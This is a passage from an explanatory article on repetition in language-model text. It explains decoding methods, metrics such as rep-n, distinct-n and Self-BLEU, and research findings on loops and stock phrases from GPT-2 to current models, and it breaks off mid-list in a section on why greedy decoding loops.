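# Repetition in language-model text, and how fine-tuning on model-written text can amplify it

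## What does it mean to call a text repetitive?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. A long run of these predictions produces a sentence, a story or an essay. Chatbots run on large language models, and they often repeat a phrase over and over or open their answers to a hundred different questions in the same way. Model-written text is also used to train newer models. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers use such text deliberately as training examples and also collect it unintentionally from a web that contains more and more of it. Repetition in one model's output could therefore carry over into the next model, and perhaps increase. How much repetition appears and carries over depends on how people generate text from a model and on what they count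 as repetition, so both need exact definitions.

### From probabilities to text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The examples below treat every word as one token.

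The probability of a whole text follows from the next-token probabilities by the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is one prediction based on all the earlier tokens, including those the model itself produced, so once a phrase is in the text, it influences every later prediction.

A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method is the rule that uses them to choose one. Jurafsky and Martin explain several decoding methods with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for": "all" (probability 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08).

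Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same model with the same opening always produces the same text.

Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding by keeping several candidate texts at once. With a beam width of 2, it keeps both "all" and "the", extends each with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities, and again keeps the best two. Suppose the most likely word after "all" has probability 0.5, while the most likely word after "the" has probability 0.9. The first text then scores 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 and the second 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.297, so beam search ranks the second higher, though greedy decoding would have missed it. Beam search does not guarantee the most probable text overall. Checking every text would, but even four words allow more than a million different texts of ten tokens, and a real vocabulary makes an exhaustive search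 impractical.

Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so "All" comes up 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that fit badly at any given point. Each has a tiny probability, but together they form a tail of the distribution that is sampled often enough to derail a text. The remaining methods all try to make these tail tokens less likely.

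Temperature does it by reshaping the distribution. Before there are probabilities there are raw scores, or logits, and in the example these are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The temperature t divides them on their way to becoming probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02, so that "all" goes from being about 5 times as likely as "that" to being about 30 times as likely. At t = 0.1 "all" has 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 work the other way, and at t = 10 the four words are almost level, at 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23.

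Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from those tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps three words in the example, because "all" and "the" reach only 0.77 and "your" brings the total to 0.92.

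| Decoding method | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |

The two truncation methods can give different results when the model's prediction is more certain. In the sharpened distribution from t = 0.1, "all" has probability 0.95 and "the" has 0.05. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 now keeps only "all", while top-k with k = 2 still keeps both words. Nucleus sampling keeps more or fewer words depending on the shape of the distribution, whereas top-k always keeps k. Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling this way because a small k makes text bland where many words would fit, and a large k admits bad words where only one or two would.

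None of these decoding methods changes the model itself. The same model can loop in most of its outputs under greedy decoding and about as rarely as people do under pure sampling, so a claim that a model repeats itself is incomplete without the decoding method.

### Loops, reuse and sameness

Researchers use the word "repetition" for three different things, and a text can be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

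The most conspicuous kind of repetition is the loop, in which a phrase repeats within one text, often until the output reaches its length limit. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a model continuing a scene aboard a doomed aircraft with "We're going to crash" over and over. To count loops, Holtzman and colleagues let a model write up to 200 tokens and recorded a loop if the output ended with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring at least three times in a row. The loop rate is the share of outputs that meet this test. The test gives only a yes or no about the ending, so it misses milder repetition and any loop that ends before the text does.

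A text can also lean on the same words and phrases without ever getting stuck. Another output in Welleck and colleagues has a basketball player being named to one team after another, with a new date each time. The changing dates keep it from being an exact loop, yet more than a quarter of its four-word sequences are copies of earlier ones. The measure for this kind of reuse is rep-n:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

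The text "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat sat" has 11 words, which form 10 overlapping pairs. Only four of the pairs are different: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat on" and "on the". So rep-2 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The formula counts only the extra copies, so the first "the cat" doesn't add to the score. Other counting rules give different scores. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) uses rep-n as its main measure but also reports rep-r, the share of words that belong to any repeated pair, including first occurrences. By that rule, the cat text scores 1.0. Papers also differ in whether they print 0.6 or 60%, and in whether n counts words or tokens.

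Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For a single text it equals 1 − rep-n, so the cat text has a distinct-2 of 0.4. Many papers instead compute distinct-n over a pool of texts, and then the score also reflects how much the texts overlap with one another.

That is repetition in the third sense, sameness across texts. Ten film reviews could all consist of the same sentence, in which no pair of words occurs twice. Each review would have a rep-2 of 0 and contain no loop, so a reader who saw only one would notice nothing wrong. Over all ten, distinct-2 would drop to 0.1.

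Self-BLEU measures sameness more directly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores one output with the other outputs as references, repeats this for many outputs, and averages the results. The ten identical reviews would score 1, the maximum. The comparisons take a lot of computation, so Holtzman and colleagues scored only 1,000 of their 5,000 outputs, each against the other 4,999. A high Self-BLEU means low variety, but Guo and colleagues report 1 − Self-BLEU, so higher numbers in their results mean more variety.

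A faster method is to join all the texts into one file and compress it with a program such as gzip, since repetitive text compresses well. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared such scores on news summaries and found that compression captures much the same information as the slower counts of shared word sequences. It recommends reporting compression together with Self-BLEU and self-repetition, a count of four-word sequences that recur in other outputs, because the three scores overlap little.

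### Why length distorts the scores

Longer texts look more repetitive even when nothing about the writing has changed. Every further word adds one to the total, but it adds to the number of different words only if it is new, and new words become rarer as the text grows. If a program picks words at random from a list of 1,000, each equally likely, its expected distinct-1 (different words divided by total words) is 0.95 after 100 words, 0.63 after 1,000 and 0.10 after 10,000, even though it picks words the same way throughout.

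Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found the same decline in sentences from film subtitles and in artificial text from a fixed word distribution. Their remedy is to divide the number of different words by the number that blind picking would produce:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

where N is the number of different words, C the total number and V the size of the vocabulary. The blind machine now scores about 1 at every length. When crowdworkers rated the variety of ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score agreed with them better than plain distinct-1 did, though often only slightly (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on another). The adjustment is also imperfect, since real words are far from equally likely, and on text from Twitter the adjusted score still fell with length. Plain distinct remains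 in wide use, according to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026).

Many researchers cut all texts to the same length. *SPA* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to models by training them on rewritten articles, dropped every text under 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100. This method is crude but works, and skipping it can produce nonsense. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles of about 450 words score as less varied than human summaries of about 50 words, although people wrote both. Length also affects loop rates. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, the apparent drop in looping with wider beams was largely due to shorter outputs.

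### Repetition that belongs in a text

The sensible standard for repetition is human text of the same kind and length, not zero. A biography repeats its subject's name, a song repeats its refrain, and a contract repeats its defined terms because a synonym could lead to a legal dispute. Li and colleagues give the example of an encyclopedia passage on army overcoats, in which one rank of general wears rows of nine buttons in groups of three and another wears rows of eight in groups of two. The wording recurs because the facts are parallel. They contrast this passage with a model's sentence, "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict". Rep-n counts the copies in both passages alike, whether or not they serve a purpose. Decoding rules that forbid a model to use any word sequence twice also ignore this difference, and Welleck and colleagues object that they remove repetition that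 people would naturally write.

### Perplexity, fine-tuning and rounds

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a given model to predict:

perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

The exponent averages over the length of the text. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with probability 0.77, the two-word text has a perplexity of (0.44 × 0.77)^(−1/2), or about 1.7. A perplexity of 4 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split it the same way.

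Low perplexity on human text is a sign of a good model, but very low perplexity on text the model wrote is a warning, because it means that every word was easy to predict, as in a loop. High perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is bad, since an unusual but well-formed sentence also scores high.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of text, such as medical records or pairs of questions and answers. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This lowers the model's perplexity on the new text, whatever that text contains.

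A round is one cycle of producing text with a model and training the next model on it. Many papers call this a "generation". Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a first model on human-written examples. That model then wrote a synthetic dataset with the same number of examples, on which they fine-tuned a second model, and they continued this way up to a sixth. Each time, they started from a fresh copy of the same base model, and they trained every model after the first only on its predecessor's output. They note that in practice developers would also have the human text and the output of all earlier models to train on. In every design, the decoding method affects the training data, since the same model writes a different dataset under greedy decoding than under pure sampling.

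## Is text from a language model more repetitive than human writing?

Text from a language model is far more repetitive than human writing under some decoding methods, but under others it loops no more often than human text does. An experiment on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows this most clearly. Today's chat models seldom loop in ordinary use, but they reuse certain phrases much more than people do.

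### Loops in GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continue web documents it had not seen in training, given up to 40 tokens from the start of each. They collected 5,000 continuations for each decoding method. Each continuation ended at an end-of-document marker or at 200 tokens. They then checked the continuations and human text for loops, where a text ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

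| Text | Loop rate | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.44 | – |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
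| Stochastic beam search, width 16 | 0.32% | 19.20 | 0.28 | – |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Under greedy decoding, 3,683 of the 5,000 texts ended in a loop, more than 250 times the human rate. Randomness accounted for most of the difference between methods. Stochastic beam search, which draws its candidate texts at random instead of always keeping the most probable ones, looped in 0.32% of outputs, while ordinary beam search of the same width looped in 28.94%. Top-k sampling with k = 40 looped in 0.78% of texts, but adding a temperature of 0.7, a common combination at the time, made it less random and raised the rate to 8.86%. Every random method began to loop when Holtzman and colleagues set its parameter low enough, because it then behaved much like greedy decoding.

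Beam search can also look less repetitive than it is because it favours short outputs. Each added token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1, so longer outputs tend to score lower. As Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam, the average output became steadily shorter, while the number of different three-token sequences stayed the same and far below the human level. At widths of 64 and above, the search tended to end the text immediately after the opening, which avoids loops only by adding no text.

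Perplexity rises down the table almost as steadily as the loop rate falls. Greedy decoding and beam search have a perplexity of about 1.5, which means that GPT-2 gave nearly every token a high probability. Human text scored 12.38 with the same model. People rarely write many predictable words in a row, so searching for the most probable text produces text unlike human writing. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar texts are to one another, follows the same general pattern. Greedy outputs were much more alike than human texts (0.50 against 0.31), and purely sampled outputs were slightly less alike than human texts (0.28).

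### The unreliable tail

When GPT-2 generated text by pure sampling, which uses the model's probabilities unaltered, 11 of 5,000 texts looped, compared with 14 of 5,000 human-written texts. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so it is reasonable to treat the two rates as equal.

Pure sampling did produce worse text. Its perplexity of 22.73 is nearly twice the human figure, and Holtzman and colleagues describe the outputs as incoherent and almost unrelated to the opening. One output contains the invented word "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird. They blame what they call the unreliable tail, the badly fitting tokens to which the model gives too much probability in total. If these tokens have a combined probability of 1% at every step, a text of 200 tokens has a chance of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of avoiding them all, so about seven texts in eight contain at least one.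 Once chosen, such a token stays in the text, and the model bases all its later predictions on it.

Cutting off the tail is therefore worth some loss of variety. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token could occur at that point in human text.

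Perplexity and loop counts don't measure whether a text makes sense, so Holtzman and colleagues also used human ratings. For each method tested, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. The researchers then used a simple classifier to distinguish model text from human text, based only on the human rating and the probability that GPT-2 assigned to the text. The score, called HUSE, is near 1 if the classifier can barely tell the two apart and near 0 if it nearly always can. A method can score low by producing nonsense, which lowers the ratings, or by producing text that is too predictable, which raises the probabilities. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and pure sampling 0.67. Top-k sampling with k = 40 scored only 0.19, although it hardly ever looped.

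The argument for nucleus sampling is that it came close to human text on loops, perplexity, Self-BLEU and HUSE all at once. It only narrowly beat its best rival, top-k sampling with k = 640, which matched the human loop rate exactly and scored 0.94 on HUSE, compared with 0.97 for nucleus sampling. Holtzman and colleagues object that with such a large k the probability of the texts often varies a great deal, which they take as a hint of incoherence. Both methods cut off the tail of the distribution, giving most tokens a probability of zero, and in a first attempt both scored nearly 0 on HUSE for that reason alone, though people liked the text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed in a one-tenth share of the full distribution for this test, so both HUSE scores are for slightly modified versions of the methods.

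### Repetition short of a loop

Welleck and colleagues measured repetition throughout a text rather than only at its end. They trained a model on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia, gave it 50-word openings and had it write 100 more words. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in the continuations were copies of earlier ones, against 0.5% in the human originals. On a separate set of test articles, the average rep-4 was 0.44 for greedy decoding, 0.52 for beam search and 0.006 for human text. Beam search repeated more than greedy decoding, the reverse of the order in the GPT-2 table. The two tests used different models and beam widths, and here every continuation had to run to 100 words, so beam search could not end a loop by stopping early. In a comparable test, a GPT-2 model had a rep-4 of 0.51 under greedy decoding.

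Welleck and colleagues also tested whether the model tends to repeat words before any loop begins. They fed it human text and recorded the word it gave the highest probability at each position. In 62% of cases, this word had already appeared among the previous 128 words, compared with 49% for the word the human author actually wrote next. Loops could not have inflated the model's figure, because all the text before each prediction was human writing. The top predictions also included fewer different words, about 11,600 compared with 18,900 in the human text. Once a phrase does start to repeat, its probability rises with each repetition.

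These figures describe the model's top candidate, which greedy decoding always picks but sampling often doesn't. If one word from the previous sentence has a probability of 0.4 and ten new words have 0.06 each, greedy decoding repeats the old word every time, while pure sampling repeats it 40% of the time, which may be exactly how often a person would. A model's top candidates can therefore repeat too much even where its probabilities are right, so the 62% doesn't conflict with the low loop rate of pure sampling.

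### Loops in current models

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, concludes that most linguists who have compared newer models with people still find more repetition in the models' text. However, only 15 of the studies used more than one family of models, and most of the work covers English text from OpenAI's GPT models. Across a wider range of models, measured rates of repetition vary from almost none to three outputs in four.

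The low end of the range comes from chat models answering ordinary requests. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, asked for short essays on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation, up to 1,000 per topic from each model. They compared models from 2024 with newer ones, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are the smaller and cheaper members of their families. At temperature 0.5 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, an automatic filter found loops in 1.6% of the texts. For most models the rate was close to zero. Mistral was the main exception, with loops in about one in eight of its answers on health misinformation. GPT-2 often looped at this temperature, so models have improved since 2019, although the tests differ in detail.

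Loops become more common when the same kind of model has no clear task. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models (ones anyone can download) openings such as "Actually," and let them write up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1.0 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. They left out the chat template, the standard wrapper that marks who is speaking in a conversation. With the template, the models tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted instead of writing at length. Of 256,000 outputs, 6.8% contained a loop, defined as a phrase of at least ten characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. The rate was 1.9% for the DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of loops continued to the length limit.

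Many of these loops repeat a chatbot's polite phrases, even though there is no user to address. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appear in more than a quarter of the loops from Qwen and from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. Other GPT-OSS loops contain almost only formatting marks, which would bother a reader less than a repeated sentence.

Of the loops that Kwon and Zou found, DeepSeek's began earliest, after about 3,000 characters on average, and GPT-OSS's began after about 6,900. In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues stopped their texts at 200 tokens, roughly a thousand characters of English. That cut-off would have hidden most of the loops that Kwon and Zou found, so a low loop rate in short answers doesn't mean the rate will be low in long ones.

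Models still often repeat themselves under greedy decoding. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their parameters removed to save computation, also tested an intact model for comparison. That model got stuck repeating a single short phrase in 5.9% of its outputs under sampling and 26.6% under greedy decoding. Replacing just two tokens where each loop began cut these rates to 0.7% and 10.8%.

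Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, have the highest current rates of looping. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the problems from a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, allowing about 30,000 tokens per answer. Under greedy decoding, the share of looping answers ranged from 4% for QwQ-32B to 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Small models trained on a larger model's output looped especially often. One small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. In all the models, looping became less common as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Several ordinary chat models barely looped on the same problems even under greedy decoding, so the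 76% rate is poor evidence about chatbots in general.

How strictly researchers define a loop can change such results more than the choice of model. Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times anywhere in it. When they relaxed the rule to a sequence of 10 occurring 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B, one of the best models in the test, rose from 4% to 49%. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a long formula that the solution needed repeatedly.

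Commercial services can also produce loops. *LZ Penalty* (2025) calls them uncommon in leading products but documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the code editor Cursor. Writing in a language other than English can trigger loops. For *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), researchers had models write counterparts to collections of English and Czech texts, and several models, especially versions of Gemini, sometimes looped in Czech. The most frequent four-word sequence in the human Czech texts occurs about 15 times per million words, while one Gemini version used "a to je to" ("and that is the") 1,921 times per million. Another Gemini version filled part of a text with the word "proti" ("against").

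A finished product may also have a low rate of repetition partly because of the software that runs the model. Such software commonly offers penalties that lower the probability of tokens already in the text, as *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes, so users may see fewer loops than the model would produce without them.

### Stock phrases

Even a model that never loops can use the same expressions in story after story. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, set out to measure this habit, popularly known as "slop". They collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model they studied, in response to prompts from Reddit, and computed a ratio for every word and short phrase:

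ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

Paech and colleagues took the human frequencies for single words from a general word-frequency list, and those for phrases from creative writing on Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older works. Before counting phrases, they removed very common words such as "the" and "against", so "heart hammered ribs" represents phrases like "his heart hammered against his ribs".

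Google's gemma-3-12b used that phrase 1,192 times as often as the human writers and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times as often. The name Elara, often given to heroines, appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text. Mistral and Llama models had similarly extreme ratios. Models in the same family tended to overuse the same words and phrases, which differed between families. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

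The largest of these ratios need to be read with care because they are the extremes from a long list, and a ratio becomes enormous when the human frequency is close to zero. If people use a phrase once in ten million words and a model uses it a thousand times as often, it still appears only once in ten thousand words of the model's text. The ratio for Elara also compares fiction with a word list covering all kinds of writing, where names for fantasy heroines are rare. The phrase ratios are more trustworthy because the human text is also mostly stories. They leave little doubt that the model uses these phrases far more often than people do, even if a reader of a single story would hardly notice.

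Nucleus sampling does not reduce this kind of repetition, as Paech and colleagues point out. It removes improbable tokens, and a model's overused phrases are made of probable ones. A method that brought GPT-2's rate of repetitive loops close to that of human text can therefore fail to reduce a modern model's clichés.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) also found more repetition in model text, using a larger sample of eight million words and punctuation marks each from models and people. Distinct-4 over the whole collection was 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for people, so about 31% of the models' four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, against 11% of the human ones. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people 870 times. Part of the gap may come from topic choice, because the model text consists of answers to a set of prompts, and answers to the same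 prompt share wording whoever writes them.

Massaro's comparison of two books avoids that problem. A memoir that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 had a distinct-4 of 0.76 and used the phrase "as an AI" 110 times in about 31,000 words. A similar amount of text from *The Education of Henry Adams*, a celebrated American autobiography, scored 0.99. But the comparison is between an early chatbot and a master of English prose, so the result can't be generalized to all models or people.

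Individual models also have habits beyond favourite phrases. In the essays on health misinformation that Rudnicka and Juzek collected, Claude Haiku 4.5 used more than 30,000 contractions such as "don't" per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. Rudnicka and Juzek also found that one person's texts on a subject vary more than one model's do, although the human texts came from Reddit and the news agency Reuters and did not answer the prompts given to the models. Someone who reads many texts by one model will therefore see more sameness than someone who reads only one.

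*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared long texts by four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, with human books of the same length. Each model wrote 100 texts, and GPT-5's averaged about 600,000 characters, the length of a novel. One test measured the longest string of characters that occurs twice in a text. These strings were longer in the older models' texts than in human books, but in GPT-5's texts they were about the same length as in human books.

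GPT-5 still differed from human authors on a broader test that covered repeated strings of every length, but in the opposite direction. The estimated number of different strings grew faster with string length in GPT-5's texts than in the human books. Tanaka-Ishii interprets this as a sign that GPT-5 reuses earlier material less than human authors, who keep returning to expressions they have established and recombining them across a whole book. GPT-5's texts were also more similar to one another on these measures than the human books were.

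## Why do language models repeat themselves?

The same GPT-2 model looped in nearly three-quarters of its texts under greedy decoding but hardly at all under pure sampling. An explanation therefore has to start with how very probable text differs from ordinary text.

### Probable text and typical text

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each flip. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less likely, with a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Yet 100 heads would be very surprising, because only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences contain exactly 60 heads. Together, those sequences have a probability of about 8%. *Making the Most of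 your Model* (2024), a thesis that works through this example, puts the chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads at about 97%.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use the same coin to introduce the typical set, an idea from information theory. The information in an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, so a predictable outcome carries little. The coin's entropy, the average information in a flip, is 0.97 bits, but each flip in an all-heads run carries only 0.74 bits. The typical set contains the sequences whose average information per flip is close to the entropy. As the number of flips grows, the probability that a sequence is in the typical set approaches 1, but the all-heads sequence stays outside it.

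The original theorem assumes a process that never stops, but language models end their texts. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends the theorem to language models and concludes that their output comes from a typical set, a tiny fraction of all grammatical texts. Pure sampling therefore gives typical text, much as real flips give about 60 heads. Searching for the most probable text is like searching for the sequence of 100 heads.

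The coin example shows why the most probable text is unlike human writing, but something else must explain why that text so often loops. The coin's most likely sequence is repetitive because each flip is independent of the earlier ones. In text, every word depends on the words before it, so a model could in principle give a sentence a very low probability right after the same sentence. The most probable text would still be unusual, but it wouldn't have to loop. In machine translation, for example, the most probable text is often empty, according to earlier work that Meister and colleagues cite.

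### Do people avoid the obvious?

Human text had much higher perplexity under GPT-2 than the output of beam search did, meaning that it was far less predictable to the model. This is evidence against an explanation that Holtzman and colleagues considered, that the most probable text is good and beam search just fails to find it.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this lower predictability is intrinsic to human language. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow maxims such as giving as much information as the listener needs. They infer that people avoid stating the obvious, which gives writers a reason to avoid the most predictable continuation. They also predict that larger models are unlikely to solve the problem as long as training scores one word at a time.

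Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, came closest to testing this conjecture. They had GPT-2 write stories and a second model write news summaries, using several decoding methods. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 texts. The human texts and the best-rated machine texts had information content close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to have much less. Highly rated texts were also close to the entropy more often than random samples from the model.

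This is good evidence that readers dislike text that is too predictable, but it doesn't explain why writers avoid producing it. Coin flips also produce sequences close to the coin's entropy, without any intent to inform. If a model has learned the distribution of human text well, human text will be typical under the model whatever the writers' motives. The prediction about larger models is also hard to judge. Several ordinary chat models barely looped in tests by Pipis and colleagues, even under greedy decoding, but developers don't train chat models on next-word prediction alone.

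Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, offer a rival explanation for bad high-probability text. They argue that a little contaminated training data is enough to cause it, even in a model that makes no errors. Suppose one training document in 10,000 is blank by mistake, and all the others differ from one another. A perfect model would give the blank text a probability of 1 in 10,000, far higher than that of any particular essay. Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search, which always finds the most probable text, to find the most probable texts of a given length. These were more fluent and more relevant than the most probable texts found without a length restriction. In a model with seven billion parameters, the search still returned several kinds of bad text, so ruling out blank and very short texts solves only part of the problem.

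### Words that many others lead to

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) looked for a cause of repetition in the way words follow one another. They simplified the language model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The whole model can then be described by a single table, B, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i. If a row adds up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the text ends after word i.

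Multiplying B by itself gives the probabilities for longer journeys. The diagonal of Bᵏ contains the probability of returning to each word after exactly k steps. Such a return is a loop, as in "I like it but I", and it becomes repetition if the text immediately goes round the same loop again. Fu and colleagues add up the chances of this over all words and all loop lengths, and call the result the average repetition probability:

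R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and n is the size of the vocabulary. ζ is the share of entries in B that are above zero, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The exponent is 2k because a loop of k steps has to run twice. Dividing by (ζn)ᵏ accounts for the other paths the text could have taken. Despite its name, R is a score that can be greater than 1.

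In a language with only two words, "tick" and "tock", the score R is about 0.68 if either word can follow either word with probability 0.45 and the text ends with probability 0.1. If each word can lead only to the other, with probability 0.9, R rises to about 8.5. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it gives each word one fixed successor. Unless the text ends, it eventually returns to a word it has already used and follows the same path forever, which makes R infinite.

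When words have more than one possible successor, the sum has a simple closed form and an upper bound:

R = tr(B²(ζnI − B²)⁻¹) ≤ ‖B²‖* / σₙ(ζnI − B²)

where I is the identity matrix, ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and σₙ is the smallest of them. These quantities have no obvious meaning for text, so Fu and colleagues derive two looser bounds that do.

One of the looser bounds falls when the probabilities in each row are more even and when texts are more likely to end. This explains why a higher temperature reduces repetition. Cutting off the tail makes the rows less even, so it should increase repetition slightly compared with pure sampling. In the GPT-2 results, top-k sampling with k = 40 did loop slightly more often than pure sampling.

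The other bound depends on a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all words lead to it. "Of" has a high inflow, for example, because it is very likely to follow "kind", "sort", "instead" and many other words. A text can easily return to such a word and begin another loop. Fu and colleagues conclude that high inflow, rather than high frequency, leads to repetition. A frequent word can have low inflow if it is frequent only because it follows a few very common words. The researchers trace the problem to language itself, since every language has words with high inflow.

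The mathematics doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An upper bound only limits how large R can be, so a high bound doesn't prove that R is high. The Markov chain also ignores everything before the current word. Fu and colleagues address this with a second theorem. They show that R probably changes little if a real model's table at each step differs from B only by small random deviations that average zero. However, real models depart from the Markov chain systematically once a text begins to repeat.

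### Each repeat makes the next more likely

When Holtzman and colleagues fed GPT-2 a phrase repeated many times, the model gave the phrase a higher probability with each copy. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever the length, and even with phrases of random words. In a Markov chain, by contrast, a phrase is equally likely to follow itself whether it has occurred once or fifty times.

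Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then gave it 3,000 sentences, each repeated 100 times. A third of the sentences came from Wikipedia, a third came from books, and a third were random strings of tokens. They compared each token's probability with and without earlier copies of the sentence. With "I love oranges", for instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

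A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, whether the sentence was random or came from books or Wikipedia. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues also counted how often the repeated token had both gained probability and become the model's top candidate, which is the token greedy decoding chooses. That share grew in the same way. The probability started higher, rose faster and reached a higher level for sentences from books and Wikipedia than for random ones.

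These results explain, step by step, how greedy decoding ends in a loop:

1. Greedy decoding writes a sentence made of highly probable words, the kind that gains most from repetition.
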